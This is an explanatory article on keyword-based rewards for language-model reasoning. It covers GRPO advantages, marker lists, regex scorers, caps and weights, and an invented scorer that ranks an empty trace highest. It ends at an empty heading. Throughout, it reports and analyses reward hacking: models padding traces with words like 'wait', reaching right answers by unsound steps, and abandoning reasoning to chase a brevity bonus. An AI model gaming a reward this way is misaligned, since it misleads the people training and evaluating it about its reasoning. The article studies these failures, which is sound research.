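# Keyword-based rewards for reasoning quality, and how models learn to satisfy them without reasoning well

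## Why anyone scores reasoning by its wording

A keyword-based reward is a training signal for a language model, based on which words appear in the model's written reasoning. A program called a keyword scorer searches the text for markers, which are expressions such as "wait", "on the other hand" or "in a similar case". It treats each marker as a sign of a reasoning act, such as reconsidering a step or drawing an analogy, and computes a score from the markers it finds. Training then makes high-scoring text more likely. Keyword scorers need very little computation and work on questions that have no agreed answer, but a model can learn to satisfy them without reasoning any better.

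### Traces, policies and rewards

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is called the reasoning trace. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a template that told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, which lets people study or grade each separately.

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each point it has a probability for every token that might come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text. A model viewed as a rule that gives each possible output a probability is called a policy. Reinforcement learning changes the policy by trial and error. The model writes several outputs, a grader gives each one a number called the reward, and an update makes the higher-scoring outputs more probable and the lower-scoring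 ones less probable. Nobody has to write a good solution for the model to copy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this kind of training, describes the idea as checking the destination and skipping the path, since a trainer who can check an answer with a program doesn't need to know how to reach it.

One widely used recipe is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and DeepSeek later used for R1. For each question the policy writes a group of G outputs, and each output earns a reward r. What drives the update is the advantage, which for output i is

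A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

or, in words, the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. DeepSeek used groups of 16. Suppose that four of the 16 outputs are right and earn 1, while twelve are wrong and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right output has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update pushes up the probability of the tokens in the right outputs and pushes down the rest, within limits on how far a single update may move the policy.

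*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that if all 16 outputs earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, however many of them were wrong. Right outputs all share one advantage, so a careful derivation is reinforced no more than a lucky guess. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out to change this equal treatment of right outputs. The formula works for rewards from any source. If a marker count replaces the answer check, a trace with more markers than its group's average has a positive advantage, and its wording becomes more likely.

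### Grading the answer and grading the working

An outcome reward grades the final answer, while a process reward grades the reasoning that led to it. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) distinguish the two by timing. An outcome reward is zero at every token until the last, whereas a process reward typically arrives at the end of each step. *DeepSeekMath* uses process rewards in GRPO by normalising the step scores across the group, then setting each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. A bad step therefore counts against the tokens in it and before it, but not those after it. A keyword scorer grades the reasoning, as a process reward does, but it usually gives one number for the whole trace rather than one for each step.

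Where a program can check answers, there is a strong case for not rewarding the reasoning itself. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, only for correct answers and correct formatting, hypothesizing that human ideas of good reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning traces grew longer and contained more checking and reflection, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became more common, although nobody had rewarded it. A designer who sees this may well wonder whether rewarding the word directly would make the model improve faster.

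A better reason to look at the working is that a right answer may rest on bad steps. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four annotators examine such solutions from a small model, and sorted them into six types. In one type, an invalid method happens to give the right result, as when the model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the two sixes. In another, the model finds x = −5 when the true value is 5, but the question asks for the absolute value. In a "Miracle Step", confused working is suddenly followed by the right expression. Leading models of 2025 also reached right answers by unsound working. On a set of 32 questions, this was true of 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The researchers had picked those questions because their small model had only ever got them right by unsound means,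 so the figures don't show how common the fault is in general.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come closer to a general rate in *FAPO*. They used a language model as a judge, and it found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of the correct solutions it read from three models. They then trained a model on math problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%.

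*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that training on answers alone still encourages sound reasoning. Under the advantage formula, if sound traces reach the right answer more often than unsound ones, they score higher on average and training favours them. This is compatible with what Ding and colleagues measured. If 30% of right answers are unsound throughout a run and accuracy doubles, the number of sound solutions doubles, but so does the number of unsound ones, which is what bothers people who want to grade the working. When Ding and colleagues counted flawed solutions as wrong in a preliminary trial, the model ended with higher accuracy on the AIME but improved more slowly at first, perhaps because a shortcut can be the only way for a model to reach a right answer early in training.

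The motive is stronger in ethics, law and public policy, because many of the questions have no answer key. No program can check whether a doctor should break a confidence or a city should close a school. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, therefore grades how a model reasons about a dilemma rather than its verdict. Law is a partial exception. *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses GRPO to train a model to turn legal sources into formal programs, with rewards from a verifier that checks those programs. This may help settle what a statute implies, but it seems less able to settle whether the statute is a good one.

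### What a grade costs

Reinforcement learning requires grading a very large number of outputs. DeepSeek's training run for R1-Zero took 10,400 steps with 512 outputs each, or about 5.3 million outputs. A person grading one output per minute, day and night, would need about ten years, and some outputs were tens of thousands of tokens long.

People can write down their standards before any reasoning is scored. Experts wrote 23,018 criteria for the 1,000 dilemmas in *MoReBench*, but a person or program must still apply those criteria to every trace.

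A trained reward model, which is a network that has learned from labelled examples to predict a score, can grade in bulk, but the examples are expensive. DeepSeek assembled 66,000 pairs of answers to train one such model for general helpfulness, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes labels for single reasoning steps as costlier still. The reward model also needs retraining, because the policy keeps changing and starts to produce text unlike anything in the examples. DeepSeek refused to use neural reward models on reasoning tasks because retraining them is costly and a policy can easily exploit their errors.

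Judge models need no special training data and can at least follow an argument, but speed is a problem. Ding and colleagues found that light models gave too much weight to trivial flaws such as unsimplified fractions, while stronger ones were too slow to use during training. The team eventually trained its own small judge and ran it on separate servers.

Matching words requires only a list and a few lines of code. It needs no labels or second model and takes a tiny fraction of a second, and anyone can read the rule and see why a trace got its score. DeepSeek used a word count when training R1. To stop the model from mixing Chinese and English, it added to the reward the proportion of words in the trace that were in the target language. This made the traces easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance, and DeepSeek kept it. The count was very close to what DeepSeek wanted, which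 isn't true of counting "wait" to reward good reasoning.

In a comparison of reward types, Pan and colleagues rate rule-based rewards as easy to set up and hard to exploit, but they mean rules that compare an answer with a known truth. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that even these checks may reject a correct solution because of its format. A keyword scorer is also a rule and is just as easy to set up, but it has no known truth to compare anything with, so there is no basis for rating it hard to exploit.

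### The inferences behind the count

A count of markers is a proxy reward, a measurable score used in training in place of a quality nobody can measure directly. Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises the proxy without improving the quality, or while making it worse. The model doesn't have to intend this, because training makes high-scoring outputs more probable whatever the reason they scored well. Goodhart's law is the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975. Pan and colleagues cite simulations in which optimizing a learned proxy too far lowered the true reward.

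Scoring reasoning by keywords relies on three inferences, each of which can fail separately: that a keyword shows the model did what the word describes, that doing so influenced the answer, and that this influence made the reasoning better.

A marker such as "wait" can appear in a trace without the model reconsidering anything. For example, the trace may mention "wait times" in a discussion of hospital funding, or it may follow "Wait, let me double-check" with a repetition of the previous line.

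A reasoning step that a model really carries out may still have no bearing on its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether traces affect the answers that follow them in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They cut each trace off at successive points, made the model answer at once, and compared the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full trace. If the two hardly differ wherever the cut falls, the model had in effect settled on its answer before it began to reason. They trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the answer. In their main model, this measure of causal importance fell for 19 of the 40 kinds and ended close to zero for 18. On the puzzles where the traces mattered least and explained least, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well.

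Mang and colleagues also found evidence that a model's answer may not depend on its written reasoning. When their model could write only an answer, its 64 most likely answers included the correct one for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% for those with other types of unsound solution. They suspect that the model had memorised many of these answers. Idle reasoning is not inevitable, though. Yu and colleagues found that the causal importance of the reasoning reliably rose on puzzles where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, and that rewarding it directly increased it without reducing accuracy. But counting words in the trace doesn't show whether the reasoning affected the answer.

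A reasoning step can also change the answer for the worse. Suppose a model reaches the correct total of 84, writes "wait", checks the sum again, misreads a digit and changes the total to 94. The word "wait" marks a real reconsideration, but the reconsideration made the answer wrong. In arithmetic, an answer check would catch this. In ethics, a model may base its verdict on an analogy with a case that differs in the one respect that matters, and there is no answer key to show that the verdict was better before the analogy. Pan and colleagues observe that, without ground truth, a reward model cannot distinguish a plausible fabricated step from a valid one by the text alone. A program that searches for "in a similar case" is even less able to do so, because it matches the phrase without processing the case itself.

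Suppose, generously, that 90% of markers accompany a real act of reasoning, 90% of those acts affect the answer, and 90% of those effects are improvements. Then about 73% of markers (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) correspond to better reasoning, even before training gives the model a reason to write the words more often. A more careful word list can raise only the first of these percentages.

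## How a keyword scorer turns a trace into a number

The designer of a keyword scorer chooses a list of markers, a rule for finding them and a statistic that turns the matches into a number. Most designers also cap that number, weight it against other scores and add a reward for a correct answer. Each choice affects which text gets the highest reward, so two scorers with the same word list can push a model towards quite different writing.

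### The word list

Many keyword lists consist of words people use when they go back over something. *SRPO*, a training report that the Chinese video company Kuaishou released in April 2025, lists such words in three groups. The "recheck" group has "recheck", "reevaluate", "reexamine", "rethink" and "double check". The "hesitation" group has "wait", "but", "maybe" and "aha". The "explore" group has "another way", "another approach", "another method", "but how" and "hold on". The groups overlap a little, since any response that contains "but how" also contains "but".

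Kuaishou's team used these words to study the model and left them out of the reward. They counted the responses that contained at least one of the expressions, called them "aha responses", and found that reflection became more frequent during training. The reward was 1 point for a correct answer or 0.2 for a partly correct one, plus 0.2 for the required format, minus 0.1 for mixing languages. The model was therefore not directly rewarded for writing reflection words. If it had been, a rise in words like "wait" might have shown only that it had learned to write them.

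A different method, also called *SRPO* (2025), does reward reflection. It is for models that handle images as well as text, and it compares the model's answer before reflecting with its answer afterwards. Correcting a wrong answer adds 0.5 to the reward, and keeping a right one adds 0.25. Failing to correct a wrong answer adds nothing, and changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts 0.25. That part of the reward needs an answer key but no word list.

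Other lists contain words that often connect the parts of an explanation. Fireworks AI's *Basic Reward Function Example*, a tutorial from a company that sells model hosting and training, bases its clarity score partly on markers such as "because" and "for example". In the sample output, a text with two such markers gets full marks for explanation and a text with none gets zero.

### The matching rule

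The simplest rule looks for an exact string of characters. A program printed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds 0.2 to the reward if "Step" or "Therefore" occurs anywhere in the output. The match is case-sensitive, so "x is therefore 4" doesn't get the bonus. The rule also matches strings inside longer words, so an output containing the name "Stephen" does get it.

A regular expression is a pattern that matches a whole family of strings. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used one to reward step-by-step structure in Open R1, its public reproduction of DeepSeek-R1. d'Aliberti (2025), in *Source code for maxent_grpo.rewards.basic*, lists a step reward among functions compatible with Open R1, with this pattern:

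`(Step \d+:|^\d+\.|\n-|\n\*|First,|Second,|Next,|Finally,)`

The vertical bars separate alternatives. `\d+` matches one or more digits, `\n` a line break and `^` the start of the text. The function counts labels such as "Step 1:", a number with a full stop, lines that begin with a hyphen or an asterisk, and four words when they are capitalized and followed by a comma. It divides the count by three and caps the result at 1.

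The pattern's word list omits "Third,". Its rule for numbered steps uses `^`, which Python matches only at the start of the whole text unless the programmer sets an option, and this function doesn't set it. A numbered list of ten steps therefore yields at most one match, and none if the output opens with a thinking tag, as the format reward in the same code requires. Three lines that begin with hyphens earn the full score regardless of their content, so training on this reward favors bullet points over numbered lists, which presumably nobody intended.

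A stem-based rule strips the endings from words before comparing them, so "reconsider", "reconsidered" and "reconsidering" count as one entry. The reward then depends less on one form of a word. The rule also rewards the word in any grammatical role, including in a sentence about a committee that reconsidered its budget.

The designer also has to decide which part of the output the program searches. d'Aliberti's function searches all of it, so a bulleted final answer raises a score meant to measure the reasoning. *CLR-voyance* (2026), a system for clinical decisions about hospital patients, has an optional step reward with the same cap of three, but it counts step markers only inside the reasoning block. The standard version of the system omits this reward.

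A rule can also fail because the scorer never receives the text it needs. A member of the Open R1 team describes one such case in a discussion thread titled *Chat template foot gun with DeepSeek distilled models*. The software had already put the opening thinking tag in the prompt, but the format reward examined only what the model wrote after the prompt. A pattern that began with the opening tag therefore had little chance of matching, and a component that scores every output 0 gives the model no training signal.

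### Presence, count or density

A presence test gives full reward the first time a keyword such as "wait" appears and nothing for repeats. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, used a test of this kind as a format reward. An output earns 1 point if it contains a "Thinking" keyword and gives its answer after a row of four hash signs. By itself, this test would reward an output that had the keyword but no reasoning, so they also required at least 100 characters of reasoning to stop the model from jumping almost straight to the answer. In English, 100 characters is about one sentence, but their training questions came in ten languages, and in Chinese the same number of characters can hold a short paragraph.

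Long texts pass presence tests more easily than short ones. Suppose listed words turn up at random, once in every 200 words on average. The chance that a response of n words contains at least one is 1 − e^(−n/200), which is 39% for 100 words and more than 99% for 1,000. Kuaishou's count of "aha responses" was a presence test, and its list included "but". The responses also grew longer while the model trained on mathematics, so some of the rise in the count may have come from length alone.

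When a scorer counts every mention of a keyword, the easiest way to raise the score is repetition. Under the step pattern, three sentences that begin with "Next," score as much as three that begin with "First," "Second," and "Finally,". A designer can instead count how many different entries on the list occur, which rewards variety and encourages the model to work through the whole list. A designer can also penalize repetition separately. The penalty in d'Aliberti's code grows with the share of repeated word sequences in the output, so it would catch a sentence copied ten times but barely affect three new sentences that each begin with "Next,".

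Density is the number of markers divided by the length of the trace. A trace of 200 words with four markers has a density of 2%. If the model deletes 100 words of working that contain no markers, the density doubles to 4%, although the model has reflected no more. An uncapped density reward therefore encourages the model to shorten its trace by cutting unmarked working, as well as to add markers. *REA-RL* (2025) limits the effect by penalising only traces whose density of words such as "wait" and "but" is in the lowest fifth.

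### Caps and tiers

A cap limits how many markers can raise the score. With min(k/3, 1), where k is the number of matches, each of the first three matches adds a third of a point and later ones add nothing. The model still has an incentive to write "wait" three times, but not forty. Once every output in a group reaches the cap, they all get the same score from this component, so it no longer pushes the model to use more or fewer markers.

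The number three recurs in these scorers. Fireworks AI's *Reward Functions Overview*, a guide to a library of ready-made rewards, includes an example that sets the minimum for a step-by-step reasoning function to three steps. Neither the guide nor d'Aliberti's code explains the choice. An easy sum may need one step and a hard proof may need fifty, so a fixed cap requires too many steps in some answers and stops rewarding further steps too early in others.

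Some scorers raise the reward in steps rather than smoothly. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model write 50 reward functions for grade-school mathematics and trained a small model with each. One function counts the non-blank lines of thinking and gives −1 for none, 1 for one, 2 for two and 3 for three or more. It uses no word list, but it works like a marker count. The content of the lines doesn't affect the score, so "Hmm" on three separate lines would earn the maximum.

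Another of the 50 gives 3 points for 100 to 400 characters of thinking and −1 for any other length. Unlike a cap, this rule drops the score from 3 to −1 when the thinking exceeds 400 characters, even if the problem needs more.

### Weights and the reward for correctness

When a scorer has several components, the designer usually adds them up, each multiplied by a weight. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) gives half of its "thinking quality" score to any reasoning longer than 20 characters, 30% to step words such as "first" and "therefore", and 20% to numbered lists. Wang (2026), in *GRPO and Reflection Reward for Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, combines reasoning and correctness in the same way:

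R = λ_acc R_acc + λ_fmt R_fmt + λ_refl R_refl

The three terms are rewards for accuracy, format and reflection, and each λ is a weight. Wang based the reflection term on four habits: checking, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. The paper gives neither the weights nor the test for detecting these habits, so the formula alone doesn't show which text gets a higher reward.

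The weights determine how far good presentation can make up for a wrong answer. The program in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.3 for a final answer that it can extract and 0.2 for "Step" or "Therefore". It can only mark an answer correct if it can extract it, so a correct answer earns at least 1.3 and a wrong one at most 0.5. Wu and colleagues weighted format and correctness equally, so a wrong answer in the required format and a right answer outside it both score 1, and GRPO treats the two as equally good.

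A wrong answer can score higher than a right one. Ahmadi and colleagues always added their candidate reward functions to three base rewards. The base rewards gave 3 points for properly paired tags, 0.5 for each of four tags that occurred exactly once, and −1 for each missing tag. They also gave 3 points for a right answer and −1.5 for a clearly wrong one. With the line-counting reward added, a wrong answer with all its tags and three lines of thinking totals 6.5, while a right answer with solution tags but no thinking block totals 1. A right answer with everything in place totals 11, so answering correctly is still the best strategy, but a model that can't solve a problem gains many points by including the tags and three lines of thinking.

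Even a small weight can matter under GRPO, because the advantage formula divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the textbook program scores four wrong but extractable answers, and only one output contains "Therefore". The rewards are 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, which gives the output with "Therefore" an advantage of +1.73. A single right answer among three wrong ones would have the same advantage if the outputs were otherwise alike. Reducing the bonus from 0.2 to 0.02 would not change the advantages in the first group.

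A designer can try to prevent this by making the surface reward depend on correctness. One of d'Aliberti's functions gives 1 point for a right answer in full format and only 0.05 for a wrong one in full format. Right answers lose points for missing tags, and a right answer with no tags gets 0.05, the same as a wrong answer in full format. A function from Ahmadi and colleagues gives a right answer 2 points if the thinking contains no calculations, 3 if it contains one, and 4 if it contains at least two. A wrong answer gets 0 with at least two calculations and −1 otherwise, so including two calculations raises its score by a point.

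A bonus can fail even when it requires a correct answer. Another of the 50 functions gave 5 points for a right answer after at most 30 words of thinking, and smaller bonuses for right answers after longer thinking. The trained model wrote almost no reasoning before giving an arbitrary number, and 1,270 of its 1,319 test answers were wrong. Ahmadi and colleagues attribute their three worst results to harsh penalties with no correctness condition, but by their own description this function had one. They also explain, more specifically, that the bonus for brevity dominated training before the model had learned to solve any problems, which seems more accurate.

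All these combinations need a known answer, so on most ethics or policy questions the keyword score has to be used alone or with a judge's opinion.

### An example scorer

A small invented scorer shows how the parts work together. Call it the example scorer. It has three components, and its formula is

score = 0.4 × min(r/3, 1) + 0.3 × s + 0.3 × a

Here r is the number of reflection words in the trace. The value of s is 1 if the trace contains at least one positive and one negative sentiment word, and 0 otherwise. The value of a is 1 if the trace contains an analogy phrase, and 0 otherwise. The program ignores capitals and matches whole words or phrases from these lists:

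| Component | Markers | Statistic | Most it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | wait, reconsider, rethink, double-check | Count, capped at three | 0.4 |
| Sentiment | good, benefit, hope; bad, harm, fear | Presence of both kinds | 0.3 |
| Analogy | similar to, in a similar case, just as | Presence | 0.3 |

The question is whether a doctor may break a patient's confidence to warn someone the patient has threatened. Trace A is a compact argument that deals with the main objection:

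> The patient named his former partner, owns a gun and has set a date. She cannot protect herself from a danger she knows nothing about. Confidentiality exists so that people will seek treatment, and a narrow exception for specific threats will deter few of them. The doctor may therefore warn her, and should reveal only the threat.

Trace B contains no argument, and it would fit under almost any question:

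> Wait. Let me reconsider. Wait, this is good and bad. It is similar to other cases. So the answer depends.

Trace C has a real comparison and one reflection word:

> A doctor must keep what patients say private. Wait, the law in many places already makes doctors report certain infections to protect other people. A named threat is similar to that, because a third person is in danger and does not know it. So the doctor may warn that person.

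| Trace | Reflection words | Both sentiments | Analogy phrase | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | No | No | 0 |
| B | 3 | Yes | Yes | 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.0 |
| C | 1 | No | Yes | 0.13 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.43 |

Trace B is plainly the worst of the three (readers might disagree about whether A or C is better), but it gets the highest score. It reaches the cap by using "wait" twice and "reconsider" once. Its other 0.6 comes from "good" and "bad" in one sentence and "similar to" in the next.

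The score also doesn't depend on the conclusion. If C ended with "So the doctor may not warn that person", its verdict would contradict its reasons, but it would still score 0.43. Shuffling its sentences wouldn't change the score either. The quickest way to raise C's score would be to add "This is good and bad", which would bring it to 0.73. A careful reply to an objection would add nothing unless it used a listed word.

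Changing the statistic doesn't fix the ranking. If one reflection word earned the full 0.4, C would rise to 0.7, but B would stay at 1.0 and A at 0. Scoring by density would favour B even more, since reflection words make up 15% of its text (3 of 20 words) and only 2% of C's (1 of 50). A would still score 0 with different caps or positive weights, because it contains none of the markers that earn points.

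## Sentiment words, analogies and named features as signs of good argument

A designer who has no answer key can look for signs of good argument in the vocabulary of a reasoning trace. A mixture of praise and blame may show that the model weighed both sides, a phrase such as "similar to" may show that it compared cases, and a word such as "stakeholders" may show that it considered the people affected. Some evidence supports each of these guesses, but all of it comes from texts whose writers were not rewarded for using such words.

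### Mixed sentiment and weighing both sides

People who have thought about both sides of a proposal usually have something good and something bad to say about it. A text with only praise or only criticism is therefore more likely to be one-sided, so the example scorer rewards one positive and one negative word.

The rule works badly for dilemmas, because a dilemma is often a choice between two harms. This trace weighs both sides of the confidentiality question:

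> If the doctor says nothing, the woman may come to harm. If he warns her, other patients may stop telling their doctors the truth, and that would do harm too.

It contains no positive word from the list, so it gets nothing for sentiment. The next trace considers only one side:

> It is good to warn her, because a warning prevents harm.

That gets the full 0.3. So does a sentence that only describes the people involved, such as "He has lost hope of winning her back, and she lives in fear." The simplest text that gets the full score is "good and bad".

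A real test would have to find the reasons for and against the same action, then check that the verdict depends on how they compare. Psychologists have measured something close to this, called integrative complexity, since the 1970s. Its two parts are differentiation, which means recognizing that an issue has several sides, and integration, which means seeing how those sides bear on one another. Trained coders rate each paragraph from 1 to 7. "Doctors must keep secrets" would score near the bottom. "Secrecy brings patients to treatment, but here it puts a woman in danger" shows differentiation. A writer who adds that secrecy and warnings both exist to keep people safe, so the doctor should do whichever protects more, has begun to integrate the two.

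Coders need several weeks of training, and the work is slow. *Automated Integrative Complexity* (Conway, Conway and colleagues, 2014) presented AutoIC, a program that could replace them. It scores text by keywords, but far more carefully than a list of six sentiment words would. It has more than 3,500 root words and phrases in 13 categories, and it gives more points to phrases that more reliably accompany complex thinking. A text starts at 1, and "on the other hand" adds 2. No number of differentiation phrases can raise the score above 3. To go higher, the text needs integration phrases such as "proportional to" or "integrated with".

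On whole documents, AutoIC's scores correlated with those of expert coders at 0.82 on average, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. On single paragraphs the correlation was 0.46, or 0.41 for texts not used to build the program. A correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about 21% of the variation in the coders' scores (0.46 squared). Errors on single paragraphs partly cancel out over a long document, which probably explains much of the gap. Still, having experts choose the words carefully does help, since a general measure of analytic thinking from LIWC, a widely used word-counting program, correlated with expert scores at just 0.14.

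Errors can't be relied on to cancel in this way in a training reward, because each trace gets its own reward and GRPO compares it only with other answers to the same question. AutoIC is good at comparing very different texts. It gave classic works of philosophy an average of 2.60 and State of the Union addresses 2.10, and it put philosophy above Donald Trump's 2016 debate performances in all 153 comparisons. Sixteen answers by one model to one question about a doctor differ from each other far less than philosophy differs from a presidential debate.

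Even the coders' scores may not be the right standard. Tetlock, Metz and colleagues (2014), in *Integrative Complexity Coding Raises Integratively Complex Issues*, asked on what basis researchers should blame the program rather than the coder when the two disagree, and called for clearer rules on taking context into account. Context matters even for AutoIC's more reliable phrases, since "on the other hand" can refer to an actual hand.

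Complex thinking also isn't always better thinking. In a study of counselling for smokers, the sessions of people who went on to quit were less complex than those of people who tried and failed. Human coders found this difference, and so did AutoIC. Quitting may require single-mindedness. Even a score that perfectly measured how much someone weighs both sides would therefore not always track good judgment.

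Forecasting offers a more direct check, because forecasts can eventually be compared with what happened. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, studied 55,463 short explanations that people wrote for their forecasts in a geopolitical tournament between 2011 and 2015. They measured each forecast's accuracy against the median of other people's recent forecasts. They then fitted a combined score to predict accuracy from word count and 122 features from older text-analysis methods, including AutoIC's scores and LIWC's measures of emotional tone. The combined score correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts at only 0.06. The best single feature, a count of negations such as "not", reached 0.03. The fitting method drops features that add nothing to the others, and it dropped all three of AutoIC's measures from the model for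 single forecasts.

Chance keeps all such figures low, since somebody who rightly gives an event a 10% probability will look wrong one time in ten. But chance isn't the whole explanation, because when a language model scored the same explanations for 60 patterns of reasoning, each described in a sentence or two, the combined score reached 0.19. Averaging helped here too. For forecasters who had explained at least ten forecasts in a season, the older features reached 0.39 and the model's scores 0.51. Word counts seem to give some indication of who reasons well over a season, but very little of whether a given piece of reasoning is good.

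### Mentioning a case and mapping it

The best case for rewarding comparisons also comes from this tournament. Among the older features, one from a word-based classifier that detects comparison classes had the strongest correlation with a forecaster's accuracy, at 0.28. A forecaster uses a comparison class when she asks how often similar events have happened before, rather than considering only the details of the present one. So a program that looks only at words can detect a useful habit, at least when nobody is rewarding the words. By contrast, the fitting method gave no weight to the use of an analogy with another event, one of the 60 patterns, for either single forecasts or forecasters, although this pattern may have overlapped with others that did get weight.

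*Structure-Mapping* (1983), by the psychologist Dedre Gentner, gives an influential account of what separates an analogy from a mere mention of another case. Her theory describes a situation in terms of objects, their attributes and the relations between them. An analogy carries relations from a familiar case to a new one, and mostly leaves attributes behind. When people compare an atom to the solar system, they carry over the idea that small bodies revolve around a large one, but not the idea that the large one is yellow and hot. People prefer to carry over relations that belong to a connected system, in which higher-order relations such as "causes" link the others. Gentner calls this systematicity. *Cross-Mapped Analogies* (Gentner and Toupin, 1985) attributes the value of an analogy to these connected relations, because they can make a new situation intelligible.

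Trace C compared the patient's threat with an infection that doctors must report. If the infection is tuberculosis, the relations line up as follows:

| Relation | Infection | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| The patient endangers others | People near him may catch it | He may attack his former partner |
| They do not know of the danger | They have not heard his diagnosis | She has not heard the threat |
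| The doctor knows through treating him | She diagnosed the infection | He told her during a consultation |
| Disclosure lets them act | They can get tests and treatment | She can leave or call the police |

The higher-order relation is the reason that connects these rows. The duty of confidence gives way *because* people can't protect themselves from a danger that only disclosure would reveal. If that reason holds for tuberculosis, it somewhat supports warning about the threat.

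The analogy also has to hold despite the differences between the two cases. In the 1960s, the philosopher Mary Hesse sorted the features of two compared cases into a positive analogy (what they share), a negative analogy (how they differ) and a neutral analogy (what nobody has yet established). A difference defeats the argument if it removes the relation the conclusion depends on. It doesn't matter that the infection involves bacteria and the threat doesn't. A more serious difference is that a laboratory can confirm tuberculosis, whereas many people who make threats never act on them. The analogy therefore supports a warning only when the threat is credible. Reports of infections also usually go to a health authority rather than straight to the people at risk, so the comparison may favour calling the police over calling the woman. Someone who works through the analogy could reach a different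 verdict from the one in trace C, which is a good sign that the analogy affects the conclusion.

An empty analogy takes much less effort:

> A doctor is similar to a judge. Both are educated, respected and well paid. So the doctor may warn her.

Everything it matches is an attribute, and none of the attributes bears on secrets or danger. Gentner and Kurtz (2006) describe a match that rests on objects without deeper relations as a surface or "mere appearance" match, which people don't regard as an analogy. The example scorer gives it 0.3 for "similar to". It gives nothing to this version of the tuberculosis argument:

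> Doctors report tuberculosis without the patient's consent because the people around him cannot avoid an infection they don't know about. Likewise, the woman cannot avoid an attack she doesn't know about. But no test can confirm an intention the way a laboratory test can confirm tuberculosis, so the doctor should first judge whether the threat is serious.

Longer phrase lists would catch more analogies, but they wouldn't distinguish these two. Requiring the two cases in an analogy to share many words wouldn't help either. The case of a doctor who tells an employer about an employee's pregnancy involves a doctor, a patient and a secret, as the confidentiality question does, but nobody is in danger. It looks much closer to that question than the tuberculosis case does, but it supports the warning much less.

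Gentner's mapping rules depend only on how the two cases are written down, not on their subject matter, so a program can follow them once it has the objects and relations. Extracting those from a model's prose is harder, and the mapping alone wouldn't show whether the relations are true. A real test of an analogy would have to identify both cases, check the facts in each, confirm that the verdict rests on a relation they share, and look for differences that break the analogy.

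### Naming a consideration and using it

A designer may instead list what a good moral argument should cover, such as stakeholders, principles, consequences and uncertainty, and reward a trace for each item it names. If a trace about closing a school never mentions the pupils, its reasoning is probably incomplete, and the list makes the omission easy to see.

One sentence can earn every mark on such a list:

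> Having considered the stakeholders, the principles, the consequences and the uncertainty, I conclude that the doctor may warn her.

It would suit the other question equally well if "doctor" were replaced with "school" and the verb were changed. Trace A, by contrast, discusses the former partner and future patients, explains what confidentiality is for, and includes a prediction that a narrow exception will deter few people from treatment. It covers stakeholders, a principle and consequences without using any of those words.

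Using a consideration means letting it affect the conclusion. Adding "of course, there is uncertainty" to a trace only names uncertainty. In a trace that uses it, the argument might be that even a one-in-ten chance that the patient meant what he said justifies a warning, because a false alarm would give the woman some anxious nights while silence could lead to her death. If the chance were one in a million, the same reasoning would count against a warning. A real test would check whether the verdict, or the confidence in it, would change if the consideration did.

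Some of the 60 patterns that Karvetski and colleagues defined include this requirement. The pattern for timing, for example, requires a forecaster both to mention how much time is left and to build it into the forecast. The pattern with the largest positive weight was agreement between the explanation and the forecast, meaning that the explanation favours the outcome the forecaster rated most probable, with a similar degree of confidence. A list of words cannot detect this agreement, because it is a relation between the reasons and the conclusion. The largest negative weight for single forecasts went to extreme confidence, which a good explanation avoids.

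People who judge reasoning with a checklist can also reward the wrong things. In the tournament's last season, forecasters rated other people's explanations from 1 to 5 for how well the explanations used CHAMPS KNOW, a training checklist whose letters stand for items such as comparison classes, key players and wildcards. The average ratings of 5,190 explanations correlated with forecast accuracy at 0.07 and with length (the square root of the word count) at 0.62, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. Longer explanations have room for more checklist items, and they may also just look more thorough.

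The checklist may not fully explain the weak correlation with accuracy. In a later study with different questions, people rated explanations for helpfulness rather than against CHAMPS KNOW. Their ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.19, slightly above the 0.16 for the model-scored patterns, but length was still the best single predictor of the ratings. All these results are correlations among human writers, who gained nothing by imitating a pattern, whereas a model in training is rewarded for doing so. The model is also rewarded for meeting rubric items that only require a text to contain something.

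### A keyword reward for moral frameworks

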